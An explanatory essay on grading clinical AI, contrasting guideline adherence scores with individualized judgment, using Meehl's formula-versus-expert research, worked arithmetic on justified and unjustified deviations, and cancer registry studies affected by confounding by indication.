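# Guideline-following and individualized judgment in the evaluation of clinical AI

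## What guidelines, benchmarks and individual judgment are

Clinical AI is software that helps people make medical decisions. It suggests diagnoses, drafts treatment plans, summarises records and answers patients' questions. Most of the newer systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. Researchers and developers grade these systems mainly with exam questions, with checklists that doctors write, and by comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines. All three methods require someone to decide beforehand what a good answer looks like. Doctors have argued for decades about how far anyone can settle good care in advance, since two patients with the same disease may need different things, and the argument now extends to AI. A system that scores well may be good at treating patients or good at giving the standard answer,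 which are usually, but not always, the same.

### What goes into a guideline

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations for managing a condition, written by an expert body after reviewing the evidence. Early guidelines involved little review. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* (Waldfahrer, 2016) describes the first German guidelines for ear, nose and throat medicine, from the mid-1990s, as summaries of what experts agreed on. Critics later called this method GOBSAT, for "good old boys sitting around a table". The top class of German guideline now requires both a systematic literature search and a formal consensus procedure.

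The German guideline on severe injuries went through that full process. *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline* (Fetz, Bieler and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of specialists review the studies on a topic and propose a wording and a strength for each recommendation. Delegates from 20 medical societies and some other organisations then settle the final text at conferences under a neutral moderator. The 2016 edition had 307 recommendations on 38 topics.

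A recommendation's strength matters as much as its wording. Many guideline bodies assign strength using GRADE, a widely used method for turning evidence into advice. Under the rule in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or weak) recommendation when the balance is less clear. A vitamin D guideline, *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)*, explains that most people in the situation would want a strongly recommended treatment and only a small proportion would not, so adherence can serve as a performance indicator. When the recommendation is conditional, many would not want the treatment, and the clinician should expect different choices to suit different patients. A conditional recommendation is therefore partly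 an instruction to use judgment, and anyone who marks a doctor down for departing from one is arguably misreading the guideline.

Panels do not always separate the two clearly. Under Guyatt's rule, strong recommendations generally need evidence of high or moderate certainty. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* analysed 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines and found that almost three quarters were strong, and that 64% of the strong ones were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Most of these fit one of five recognised situations that justify a strong recommendation on such evidence, but none of the panels had explained this in the guideline.

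Even a strong recommendation allows exceptions. Waldfahrer describes guidelines as "corridors of action" for standard situations. They are not legally binding in Germany, and the physician has to decide whether a recommendation suits the patient. A doctor who knowingly departs from a recommendation should write down why. Under the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, clinicians should likewise document their reasons for departing from a strong recommendation.

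Recommendations also change. The German guideline on sudden hearing loss once stated that doctors must give 250 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, into a vein on three successive days. After reviewing the literature again, the panel changed "must" to "should". A doctor who had been giving lower doses by mouth then departed less from the guideline, even though neither the patients nor the treatment had changed.

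### How researchers calculate adherence

Guideline adherence is the share of decisions or plans that match the guideline's recommendations. *Delivery of selected guideline-based care processes in adult stroke rehabilitation*, a review that pools such figures, uses the simplest formula, dividing the number of patients who received guideline-concordant care by the number assessed. Researchers can define nearly every part of that fraction in different ways.

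In *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy*, Bahns, Scheffler and colleagues (2024) collected 53 reports and found little agreement on how to measure adherence. Some researchers counted the therapists who adhered, others the patients who got the recommended care, and others the individual procedures. Some used only strong recommendations, while others included weaker ones. Some required a therapist to meet every item, while others required only 75% or 80% of items. Bahns and colleagues found no evidence for any of these cut-offs. An earlier review of the same field found adherence rates from 1% to 100%. Differences in method probably explain that range at least as much as differences in what physiotherapists did.

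A small English study shows how much the choice of scoring rule alone can change measured adherence. In *A qualitative study of the determinants of adherence to NICE falls guideline*, McEwan, Baker and colleagues (2018) watched staff in two emergency departments look after 27 older people who had fallen. The guideline lists 11 things to assess or do. Overall adherence was 62% in one hospital and 64% in the other, but no patient got all 11. The most thorough visits covered nine items, or 82%. Those visits pass at a threshold of 75% or 80%, but if a visit must cover all 11 items to pass, adherence is zero at both hospitals.

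The effect is just as visible where care is better. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (de Wet, McKay and Bowie, 2012) reports an audit of nine Scottish general practices. Each item of recommended diabetes care reached between 82.9% and 98.5% of patients, but only 58.4% had all of them, mostly because different patients miss different items. If ten items each reach 95% of patients independently, about 60% of patients get all ten.

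Adherence figures also depend on how researchers count patients for whom the recommended treatment would be wrong. Suppose that 100 people have a condition, 80 receive the treatment, 10 have a good reason not to, and doctors forget the other 10. If researchers ignore the reasons, adherence is 80%. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a study of heart attack care in the UK, leaves out patients who declined a treatment, could not safely have it, or had another illness that made it inappropriate. Leaving out the 10 patients in the example would make adherence 80 out of 90, or 89%. De Wet and colleagues counted formally exempted patients as if they had received the care, which would make it 90%.

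Adherence rates in real data change by similar amounts. Fetz and colleagues found that 81.8% of severely injured patients had the whole-body CT scan that the German guideline strongly recommends. The figure rose to 89.2% when they excluded people who died within the first hour, people with penetrating wounds, and people whose only injury was to the head, since these groups may have had a valid reason not to be scanned. They could do calculations for only 8 of the guideline's 80 strong recommendations, because the national trauma registry lacked the data for the rest.

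An adherence rate also counts minor and serious deviations the same. *Adherence to guidelines and protocols in the prehospital and emergency care setting*, a systematic review, noted that none of its included studies addressed how serious the deviations were.

### One patient, four cases

A hypothetical 79-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has an HbA1c of 8.6%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Her hypothetical guideline recommends stepping up her drugs until the result is 8 or less, which was one of the standards in the Scottish audit. She might be otherwise well and have no trouble with her medicines. Or she might live alone and have fallen twice because her blood sugar dropped too low on her present drugs. In that case, more treatment would make a third fall more likely.

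| Facts about the patient | Doctor's plan | What it is | Adherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, no trouble with her drugs | Step up treatment | Justified following | Met |
| Well, no trouble with her drugs | Leave it, because the clinic is running late | Unjustified deviation | Not met |
| Two falls from low blood sugar, lives alone | Leave it, to avoid another fall | Justified deviation | Not met |
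| Two falls from low blood sugar, lives alone | Step up treatment | Unjustified following | Met |

A deviation from a guideline is justified when some fact about the patient makes it the better choice. It is unjustified when there is no such fact and the deviation comes from ignorance, habit or haste. Following a guideline can likewise be justified or unjustified. An adherence score records only whether the plan followed the guideline, so justified following correctly scores well and unjustified deviation correctly scores badly, but the other two cases are scored wrongly. The plan that may lead to another fall for the woman scores well, and the plan that protects her scores badly. If the adherence rate is 80%, the other 20% could all be mistakes, or none of them could be.

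Leaving valid exceptions out of the count stops the score from penalising justified deviation, but it still does not detect unjustified guideline-following. In the German trauma data, 13,369 of the 23,750 patients with an isolated head injury had the whole-body scan. Fetz and colleagues suggest that a head scan is sufficient for such patients. If so, some of those whole-body scans were unnecessary, yet the first rate counts them as successes and the second excludes them.

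Individualized judgment, or tailoring, means choosing care in light of the patient's other illnesses, circumstances and preferences. It need not depart from the guideline, and for the healthier version of the woman it leads to the same treatment. For the other version, the decision depends partly on a medical factor, the low blood sugar, and partly on a contextual factor, a fact about her life, which here is that nobody would be there to help. A doctor who misses a contextual factor and gives standard treatment that is wrong for the patient makes what researchers call a contextual error.

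Because the labels depend on the facts about the patient, a doctor can make the right choice by accident. A doctor who leaves the frail woman's treatment unchanged because the clinic is running late, without asking about falls, has made the better choice, but for a reason unrelated to her health. Nobody can distinguish this from judgment in a single case without also seeing what the same doctor does with the healthier woman.

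### How researchers grade medical AI

Clinical AI is usually evaluated with a benchmark, which *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. Every benchmark needs a reference standard, which is whatever counts as the right answer. It can be an answer key, a guideline, expert opinion or what happened to the patient.

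The oldest kind of benchmark is the multiple-choice exam. The model reads a vignette (a short written patient case), picks one of several options, and is scored on the share it gets right. The best-known example, MedQA, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026) put the top accuracy on MedQA at about 99% in January 2026, which leaves almost no room to tell strong models apart. Tests closer to practice have been harder. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks that searched the literature up to August 2025, reported that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on practice-style ones. Those models are now old, and the two ranges are not directly comparable because some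 of the practice figures are shares of rubric points or completed tasks instead of correct answers.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, for grading a free-text answer. Doctors typically write the criteria, such as "asks about allergies" or "advises urgent care", and a grader checks which ones the model's reply meets. The grader is often another language model, because expert review is slow and expensive. McKinney and colleagues advise having people check a sample of the grades and choosing a grader from a different family than the models under test, since models can be strongly biased toward output from their own family. Rubrics can credit qualities that a multiple-choice key can't, including tailoring, but only if someone wrote a criterion for them. Bedi and colleagues observe that the rubrics of one prominent benchmark, HealthBench, reward exhaustive and risk-averse replies.

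The third kind takes its answers from a guideline. The test writer picks a recommendation, writes a vignette about a patient who meets its conditions, and marks the model's plan by whether it matches. Researchers tested people this way long before they tested software. Of the 53 reports that Bahns and colleagues collected, 17 used vignettes to measure physiotherapists' adherence. The resulting score is an adherence rate, which depends on which recommendations count and how many a plan must meet. A vignette also holds only the facts its author put in. If every patient in the test fits the recommendation, no deviation can be justified, and the test cannot distinguish a model that always follows the guideline from one that follows it when it should. Vignette results also may not carry over to the clinic. Bahns and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' recommendations for written cases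 agreed only to a limited degree with their advice to similar real patients.

No single study can answer whether grading of this sort favours textbook answers over care that fits the patient, but evidence can address three narrower questions. The first is what the scoring rules reward, which a reader can learn by checking which of the four cases earn points in the keys and rubrics. The second is whether models change their advice when a relevant fact about the patient changes and keep it the same when an irrelevant one does, which requires experiments that alter the test cases. The third is whether higher scores go with better care, which requires following real patients. A favourable answer to one question doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to the others. A model might tailor its advice well on a test that gives no credit for it, or tailor it well on a test but not help patients because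 their doctors ignore it.

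## Theory: when departing from a rule helps the patient

Whether a score should reward departures from a guideline depends partly on how often people are right when they depart from rules. Psychologists began studying a version of this question decades before the first modern guidelines. They compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

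### Formulas and experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set the terms of the debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A psychologist can read the file and form an opinion, which is clinical prediction. Or a clerk can enter a few facts from the file into an equation or a table and read off a probability, which is statistical prediction. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two methods, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the expert, even though many of the equations were far from optimal.

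Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They had nearly 100 studies to draw on and reached much the same result. One of their main examples was a study by Lewis Goldberg, who had psychologists classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test alone. The psychologists got 62% right on average, and the best of them got 67%. A rule that added three scores from the test, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cut-off got 70%.

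The largest of these comparisons, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reached a more moderate conclusion. It pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

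Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer varies with tiredness, mood and the last few patients. People are also much better at collecting information than at combining it. A doctor may be the only one who notices that a patient is confused, but still give the confusion too much or too little weight against six other facts.

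Applying these results to guidelines requires some care. The studies were about prediction, and predictions can eventually be checked against outcomes. A guideline recommends a treatment, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different one. Guidelines also usually aren't equations fitted to data. Panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, and there is no particular reason to expect such a rule to beat a good doctor.

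### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data, so the expert should drop the 90% estimate and predict that the professor will stay home.

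Overruling the equation is safe here because anyone can check the fact and see whether it makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. A doctor's feeling that a patient is somehow different is a much weaker reason to overrule it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overruling less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

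A fair objection to some of this evidence is that Goldberg's psychologists saw only the test scores, so they had no chance of finding a broken leg. In 1996, William Grove and Meehl discussed the same 136 studies and counted eight that clearly favoured the clinicians. They attributed these to a mixture of chance and the clinicians having more information than the formula. But more information doesn't reliably help. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview.

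The 79-year-old woman with diabetes, who has fallen twice because of low blood sugar, is close to a broken-leg case. Her falls are on record and are a clear reason not to intensify her drug treatment. But falls are common at her age, so a guideline panel could add them as an exception, and a doctor who left her treatment unchanged would then be following the guideline. The number of justified deviations therefore depends on how detailed the rule is.

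### What a trial average leaves out

Another argument for departing from guidelines is that the randomised trials behind them mainly measure average effects, which may be a poor guide to a particular patient. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients*, describe evidence-based medicine as forecasting from a reference class, a group of similar patients whose results are used to predict the patient's own. Traditionally, the reference class is everyone in the trial. Their guidance, the PATH Statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity), instead recommends predictions that use several of the patient's characteristics at once.

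Researchers have usually looked for differences in treatment effect by dividing trial participants by one characteristic at a time, such as sex or diabetes status. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) explains that such comparisons easily turn up false differences and miss real ones. Their results also conflict for individual patients, because every patient belongs to many subgroups. A man with diabetes and healthy kidneys may be in one subgroup that seems to benefit and another that doesn't.

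When a trial shows that a treatment works, the PATH Statement recommends grouping the patients by how likely they were to have the bad outcome without it. The net benefit can differ between these groups even if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks but causes a serious bleed, about as bad as a heart attack, in 1 patient in 100. Among 100 patients with a 20% risk of a heart attack, it prevents five heart attacks and causes one bleed, a net benefit of four events prevented. Among 100 patients with a 2% risk, it prevents half a heart attack on average and still causes one bleed, a net harm of half an event. In a trial with equal numbers of both, the drug would prevent a net 1.75 events per 100 patients. A guideline based on that average would recommend the drug to everyone, including the half who are better off without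 it.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports covering 162 trials to see how often researchers find differences like this. They judged that 24 of the reports had found differences that were both credible and large enough to justify different treatment for different patients. This rate does not apply to medicine in general, because the review covered only analyses that cited the PATH Statement, whose researchers were therefore looking for such differences.

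Credibility depended heavily on the method. When analyses that sorted patients by risk claimed to find a difference, 87% of the claims were credible, compared with 32% for "effect models", which estimate each patient's benefit directly, typically from many characteristics. Half of the effect models tested 17 or more characteristics, and only 10 of 41 checked their predictions on separate data. Of the twelve effect models that used trials in which the treatment had no overall effect, eleven claimed that the effect varied between patients, but the reviewers found only three of those claims credible. Like clinicians who overrule formulas, statisticians who use too many variables seem to find exceptions that aren't there.

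A patient who fails to benefit from a rule is an exception, in the sense that matters here, only if some fact available at the time makes another choice better. In the example, 95 of the 100 high-risk patients take the drug without avoiding a heart attack because of it, but they don't count as exceptions because nobody could have identified them beforehand. Cancer specialists have found some such facts. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2026) gives the example of HER2, a protein whose level in a breast tumour helps to show whether the drug trastuzumab is likely to work. Intensive care specialists have had less success, partly because labels such as sepsis cover patients whose underlying illnesses differ, and a single blood marker cannot capture those differences.

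The argument from trial averages mainly supports more detailed guidelines, rather than intuition over rules. A model that predicts benefit from a patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function is itself a formula, and Meehl would not have objected to it. A case for the doctor's own judgment has to rest on what the detailed guideline still leaves out.

### The case for clinical judgment

The best-known definition of evidence-based medicine gives judgment a central place. In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) defined it as the "conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. They insisted that it could not be "cookbook" medicine, because doctors who practise it combine that evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's choice. In their account, doctors use their expertise to judge whether the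 research applies to a patient at all, and that expertise includes finding out about the patient's predicament and preferences.

The movement had sounded less favorable to judgment four years earlier, in its founding statement of 1992. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine* (2018) quotes that statement, which played down intuition and unsystematic experience as "sufficient grounds for clinical decision making". The word "sufficient" shows that even the 1992 statement left room for experience and objected only to doctors relying on it alone.

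Meehl's evidence is about prediction, so it doesn't bear on the part of this case that rests on patients' preferences. A formula can estimate how much a drug would lower a woman's chance of a stroke, but whether the reduction is worth daily nausea is up to her. If she decides it isn't, not taking the drug is the better choice for her, and no trial result could show otherwise.

Mark Tonelli, an American physician, went further. In *The Philosophical Limits of Evidence-Based Medicine* (1998), he argued that more research on groups cannot close the gap between findings about groups and a decision about one person. He later listed five things a doctor should consider: clinical research, clinical experience, knowledge of how the disease works, the patient's goals and values, and the features of the health system. None automatically comes first, so the doctor has to weigh them afresh in each case.

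This is a reasonable description of what good doctors do, but in the studies that Meehl and his successors collected, experts did poorly at weighing many considerations in their heads. Sackett and Tonelli explain why a doctor will sometimes need to depart from a rule, but they don't show that doctors do so in the right cases. They also don't say how good a doctor would have to be at choosing those cases for patients to benefit, which we can work out with simple arithmetic.

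### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition covered by a guideline. The recommended treatment is best for 900 of them. The other 100 are exceptions, for whom some fact makes a different treatment better. A doctor who always follows the guideline (the "follower") makes the right choice for 900 patients and has 100% adherence.

A careful doctor tries to pick out the exceptions. She spots 60 of the 100 exceptions and treats them correctly, which makes 60 justified deviations. She also wrongly departs from the rule for 5% of the 900 typical patients, which makes 45 unjustified deviations. She is right for 855 typical patients and 60 exceptions, a total of 915, which is 15 more than the follower. But her 105 deviations reduce her adherence to 89.5%.

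A hasty doctor spots the same 60 exceptions but wrongly departs from the guideline for 10% of typical patients. His 90 unjustified deviations outnumber the 60 justified ones, so he is right for only 870 patients. His patients would do better overall if he always followed the guideline.

The difference between the careful doctor and the hasty one is a few percentage points in how they treat ordinary patients. Mistakes of that kind matter so much because there are nine ordinary patients for every exception. In general, a doctor who uses judgment does better than the follower when

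*h* × *p* × *G* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the share of patients who are exceptions, and *h*, the hit rate, is the share of exceptions that the doctor spots and treats correctly. *G* is the gain to each of those correctly treated patients. The false-departure rate, *f*, is the share of typical patients for whom the doctor wrongly departs from the rule, and *L* is the loss to each of them. The left side is the benefit of justified departures per patient seen, and the right side is the harm of unjustified ones per patient seen.

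If gains and losses are the same size, *G* and *L* cancel out, and a doctor's departures help patients overall only if more than half of them are justified. With 10% exceptions and a hit rate of 60%, the doctor breaks even at a false-departure rate of 6.7%, or 60 of the 900 typical patients. The careful doctor is below that rate, with 57% of departures justified, and the hasty doctor is above it, with 40%.

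Whether using judgment is a good policy depends on the guideline as well as the doctor's skill. Suppose a panel rewrites the guideline to cover most of the known exceptions, so that it is wrong for only 20 patients in 1,000. If the careful doctor's rates stay the same, she now makes 12 justified deviations and 49 unjustified ones. She is right for 943 patients, while the follower is right for 980. If instead the patients have so many other illnesses that the guideline is wrong for 300 of them, the same doctor is right for 845 and the follower for only 700.

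### Changing the stakes

Gains and losses are rarely the same size. If a doctor steps up treatment for the woman who has fallen, she could break a hip. If the doctor wrongly holds back treatment from her healthier counterpart, that patient might have slightly high blood sugar for a few months, which the doctor can correct at the next visit. In other cases, holding back is the greater risk, such as when a doctor withholds an antibiotic from someone who turns out to have a serious infection.

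The table below adds a reluctant doctor, who overrules the guideline only when very sure, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested clinicians might. This doctor spots only 40% of exceptions but wrongly overrules the guideline for 1% of typical patients. The last three columns give the total benefit compared with always following the guideline, counting the smaller of the two stakes as one point per patient.

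| Doctor | Adherence | Right for | Equal stakes | Gain five times the loss | Loss three times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 100% | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 95.1% | 931 | +31 | +191 | +13 |
| Careful | 89.5% | 915 | +15 | +255 | −75 |
| Hasty | 85% | 870 | −30 | +210 | −210 |

If missing an exception is as bad as departing wrongly, the reluctant doctor does best, despite missing more than half of the exceptions. If missing an exception is much worse, the careful doctor does best, and even the hasty doctor does better than the reluctant one. If departing wrongly is much worse, only the reluctant doctor does better than the follower. So whether doctors overrule guidelines too readily depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and that varies by disease.

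### What a score has to measure

Ranking by adherence puts the follower first, the careful doctor second and the hasty doctor last. With equal stakes, the careful doctor should come first and the follower second. Counting deviations as a sign of thoughtful care would be no better, because it reverses the adherence ranking and puts the hasty doctor first. A doctor who treated all 1,000 patients correctly would have 90% adherence.

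A doctor with 89.5% adherence could be right for 795 to 995 patients, depending on how many of the 100 exceptions are among the 105 deviations. Finding where a real doctor falls in that range requires looking at the reasons for the deviations, as some studies of medical records have done.

Counting correct choices is better, if the correct choice for each patient is known. It still treats every mistake as equally serious, and small differences are hard to detect. The careful doctor and the follower choose differently for 105 patients, and she is right about 60 of them. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in six. So even a test with 1,000 cases could not reliably show that the careful doctor is better than the follower.

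A more useful test would report the hit rate and the false-departure rate separately, so that readers could apply their own stakes and estimate of how common exceptions are. This requires enough cases of both kinds, because a test with only typical cases can't measure the hit rate, and on a test with only exceptions, someone who always departs from the guideline gets a perfect score. A test with a realistic mixture can have too few exceptions. If 10% of 50 cases are exceptions, there are only five, and each one missed lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points. Test writers can avoid this problem by writing each case twice, with and without the fact that justifies departing from the guideline.

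## Observational studies of doctors who depart from guidelines and override alerts

Researchers have studied how often doctors are right to depart from guidelines by asking doctors for their reasons, comparing the survival of patients treated on and off guideline, and having reviewers judge individual exceptions. More recently, economists have tested whether doctors depart from guidelines for the patients who would benefit. In all of these studies, researchers observed ordinary practice without randomly assigning patients to doctors who follow guidelines or doctors who don't, so the results are hard to interpret.

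### The reasons doctors give

Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, reviewed 76 articles, which included 120 surveys of doctors, and sorted the reasons they found into seven kinds of barrier. A doctor may not know that the guideline exists, or may have heard of it without knowing what it recommends. A doctor who does know may disagree with it, feel unable to follow it, doubt that it will help, or keep to old habits. The seventh kind is external, such as a lack of time or money, or a patient who wants something else.

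In 36 of the 46 surveys that asked about awareness, at least a tenth of the doctors did not know of the guideline. But 58% of the surveys asked about only one kind of barrier to following guidelines, so they can't show which kind matters most.

Cabana and colleagues wanted to help raise adherence to guidelines, and they defined a barrier as anything that limits complete adherence. By that definition, a doctor who has never heard of a guideline faces a barrier, and so does a doctor who has read it and sees that it doesn't suit the patient. The framework therefore lists reasons for unjustified and justified deviation together, as obstacles to remove.

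A Dutch survey of general practitioners, *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, used the same categories for 16 recommendations. On average, only 9% of the doctors cited not knowing a recommendation well enough, while 25% said it did not apply to their patients. The 25% may reflect individualized judgment, but the answers about one recommendation, to hold off antibiotics for the first three days of a mild eye infection, are less flattering. Of 122 doctors, 76% named patients' preferences as a barrier, since patients often expect or demand antibiotics. Preferences can justify a departure, but a patient's insistence on an antibiotic that will do little for him is a weak reason for one.

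Kolkhir, Pogorelov and colleagues (2018), in *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, surveyed doctors worldwide about hives that keep returning for more than six weeks. Of the 1,140 who replied, 339 either deviated from the guideline they used or followed none. They could choose several reasons. The most common, chosen by 43.9% of the 339, was that they relied more on their own experience, while 29.8% said the guidelines oversimplified a complex disease and 20.3% said some recommendations could not be carried out in their country. The survey went to 32,356 people and only 3.5% completed it, so the percentages may not hold for doctors in general.

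A doctor's reliance on experience is a reason to distrust guidelines, but it isn't a fact about the patient. It is close to what Meehl warned about, because it can justify an exception for any patient. The complaint that guidelines oversimplify is more promising, but a doctor would still have to name what the guideline leaves out and show that this patient has it.

Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 cancer doctors at seven Sydney hospitals for *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology*. Twenty-five said that guidelines do not or cannot cater for all the complexities of patients, and 13 described changing the recommended treatment, mostly because they feared the patient would not tolerate it. Only five appealed to the "art" of medicine. Still, 24 found it reassuring to check their plans against a guideline. Twelve said that they justified their changes to colleagues,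 through peer review or at a team meeting, and recorded them. A doctor who has to explain a departure to colleagues needs a reason that those colleagues can check, which is roughly what Meehl's broken-leg case requires.

These surveys and interviews rely entirely on doctors' own accounts. A doctor who forgot a treatment may sincerely remember having had a reason for omitting it, and one who wrongly departed from a guideline has usually not noticed the mistake.

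### Survival on and off guideline

Cancer researchers have often compared patients' survival, because registries record both the treatment and the date of death. They usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups die during follow-up. A ratio of 1.33 means one group's death rate is 33% higher than the other's.

In a large Californian study of ovarian cancer led by Robert Bristow, only 37% of the women received the treatment that US guidelines recommend, and the rest had a hazard ratio of 1.33 for death from the disease, according to the medical news site MDedge. *Effects of guideline adherent adjuvant treatment in primary breast cancer* (2012), a German study of 3,976 women, found a much larger ratio of 2.57 for death from any cause. (Some later papers give 2.85 for this group of women, but the study's own abstract gives 2.57.) Survival in the German study was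 worse the more recommendations a woman's treatment violated.

The broadest summary is *Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology* (Ismaila, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2025), which covers 75 studies, 33 of which could be pooled. Patients whose care followed the guideline had a hazard ratio for death of 0.64, meaning that the others died at a rate about 56% higher. Results varied widely between studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from 0.24 to 1.04, so a new study could find a very large advantage for adherence or none. Ismaila and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low, mainly because the studies were observational and varied so much.

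They also found no study that measured quality of life. This omission matters most for the oldest patients, who may accept a slightly shorter life to avoid a few bad months. In one of the studies they reviewed, 66% of rectal cancer patients in their eighties who received guideline treatment had complications, compared with 34% of those who received something else. In another, of 159 people aged 80 or over with head and neck cancer, two-year survival was 62% with guideline treatment and 66% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

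### Confounding by indication

Doctors tend to withhold harsh treatments from frail patients, who die sooner regardless of treatment. The group treated off guideline therefore starts out sicker, which partly explains its higher death rate. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the patient's condition influences both the treatment and the outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a guideline recommends chemotherapy for 1,000 patients, 700 fit and 300 frail. Suppose also that the chemotherapy is useless, and that 10% of the fit patients and 50% of the frail ones die within five years with or without it. Doctors give it to 90% of the fit patients but only 40% of the frail ones.

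| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 630 | 63 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Frail | 120 | 60 (50%) | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| All | 750 | 123 (16%) | 250 | 97 (39%) |

The treatment had no effect, but in the bottom row alone, patients left untreated against the guideline appear more than twice as likely to die. The whole difference arises because 72% of them are frail, compared with 16% of the treated patients.

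The same comparison can even make a harmful treatment look good. Suppose the chemotherapy raises the death rate of frail patients from 50% to 55%. Doctors were then right to deviate from the guideline for all 180 frail patients they left untreated. But deaths among treated patients rise only from 123 to 129, which gives a death rate of 17%, still far below the 39% among untreated patients.

Researchers try to solve this by comparing similar patients. In the table, comparing fit patients with fit patients and frail with frail gives the right answer, but only if the records show who is frail. Suppose the registry wrongly lists half of the frail patients as fit. Among the 850 patients now listed as fit, 13% of the treated and 33% of the untreated die, so the false difference is as large as before, even after adjustment for recorded frailty.

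Real registries have this weakness. *Nonadherence to Multimodality Cancer Treatment Guidelines in the United States* (Tchelebi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined 178,005 patients with one of five types of cancer and found that 9% were treated off guideline. The database recorded a summary score for each patient's other illnesses, but not the illnesses themselves or the doctor's reason for departing from the guideline. When researchers look up the reasons, they often find illness. *Enhancing ovarian cancer care*, a systematic review, describes an audit of patients in Alabama, all of whom saw a specialist in gynaecological cancer. About a fifth did not get the recommended care, most often because of another illness.

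The size of some results also suggests confounding. *Impact of deviation from guideline recommended treatment on breast cancer survival*, a study of 19,241 women in Asia, found a hazard ratio of 2.28 for women who did not get recommended radiotherapy. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who is treated. In 2011, the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled 17 trials of radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery and found that it cut the risk of dying from breast cancer within 15 years from about 25% to 21%, a ratio of roughly 1.2. The patients and measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

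The German finding that survival fell with each additional violation doesn't prove that the violations reduced survival either. Omitting treatment could produce this pattern, but so could frailty, because the frailest women are also the most likely to miss several treatments at once. Older women in that study received less adherent care.

Still, confounding can't explain everything. Trials have shown that many of these treatments work, so patients who miss them for no good reason must lose some benefit. Tchelebi and colleagues, who included only patients who had received surgery or radiation aimed at the tumour, found that off-guideline care was generally more aggressive than the care the guideline recommended. Some patients with anal cancer, for example, had major surgery and a permanent colostomy when the guideline recommended chemotherapy and radiation. Frailty is a poor explanation for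 that choice. If surgeons operate on the fitter patients, confounding could even make the deviation look safer than it is.

### The adherence paradox

In *The adherence paradox*, Jacke, Albert and Kalder (2015) reported a result that seems to favour deviating from guidelines. They compared women treated for breast cancer in one German district in 1996–97 with women treated there in 2003–04. Between the two periods, Germany introduced stricter national guidelines and certified breast centres, where panels of specialists discussed each patient. Jacke and colleagues defined 104 indicators of guideline care and counted a woman's treatment as adherent only if it violated none of the indicators that applied to her.

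The share of patients treated according to guidelines rose from 13% to 35%. Five-year survival, adjusted for factors such as age and tumour size, hardly changed among these patients, going from 89.6% to 89.9%, but rose from 76.4% to 84.6% among patients treated off guideline. In the later period, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Jacke and colleagues suggested that the panels were responsible. They thought that doctors in the 1990s often deviated because they didn't know or accept the guidelines, while the later panels deviated deliberately, to suit the patient. If so, the deviations had changed from mostly unjustified to mostly justified. The study didn't test this explanation. Nobody checked which deviations came from a panel's decision, and the records didn't include the patients' preferences.

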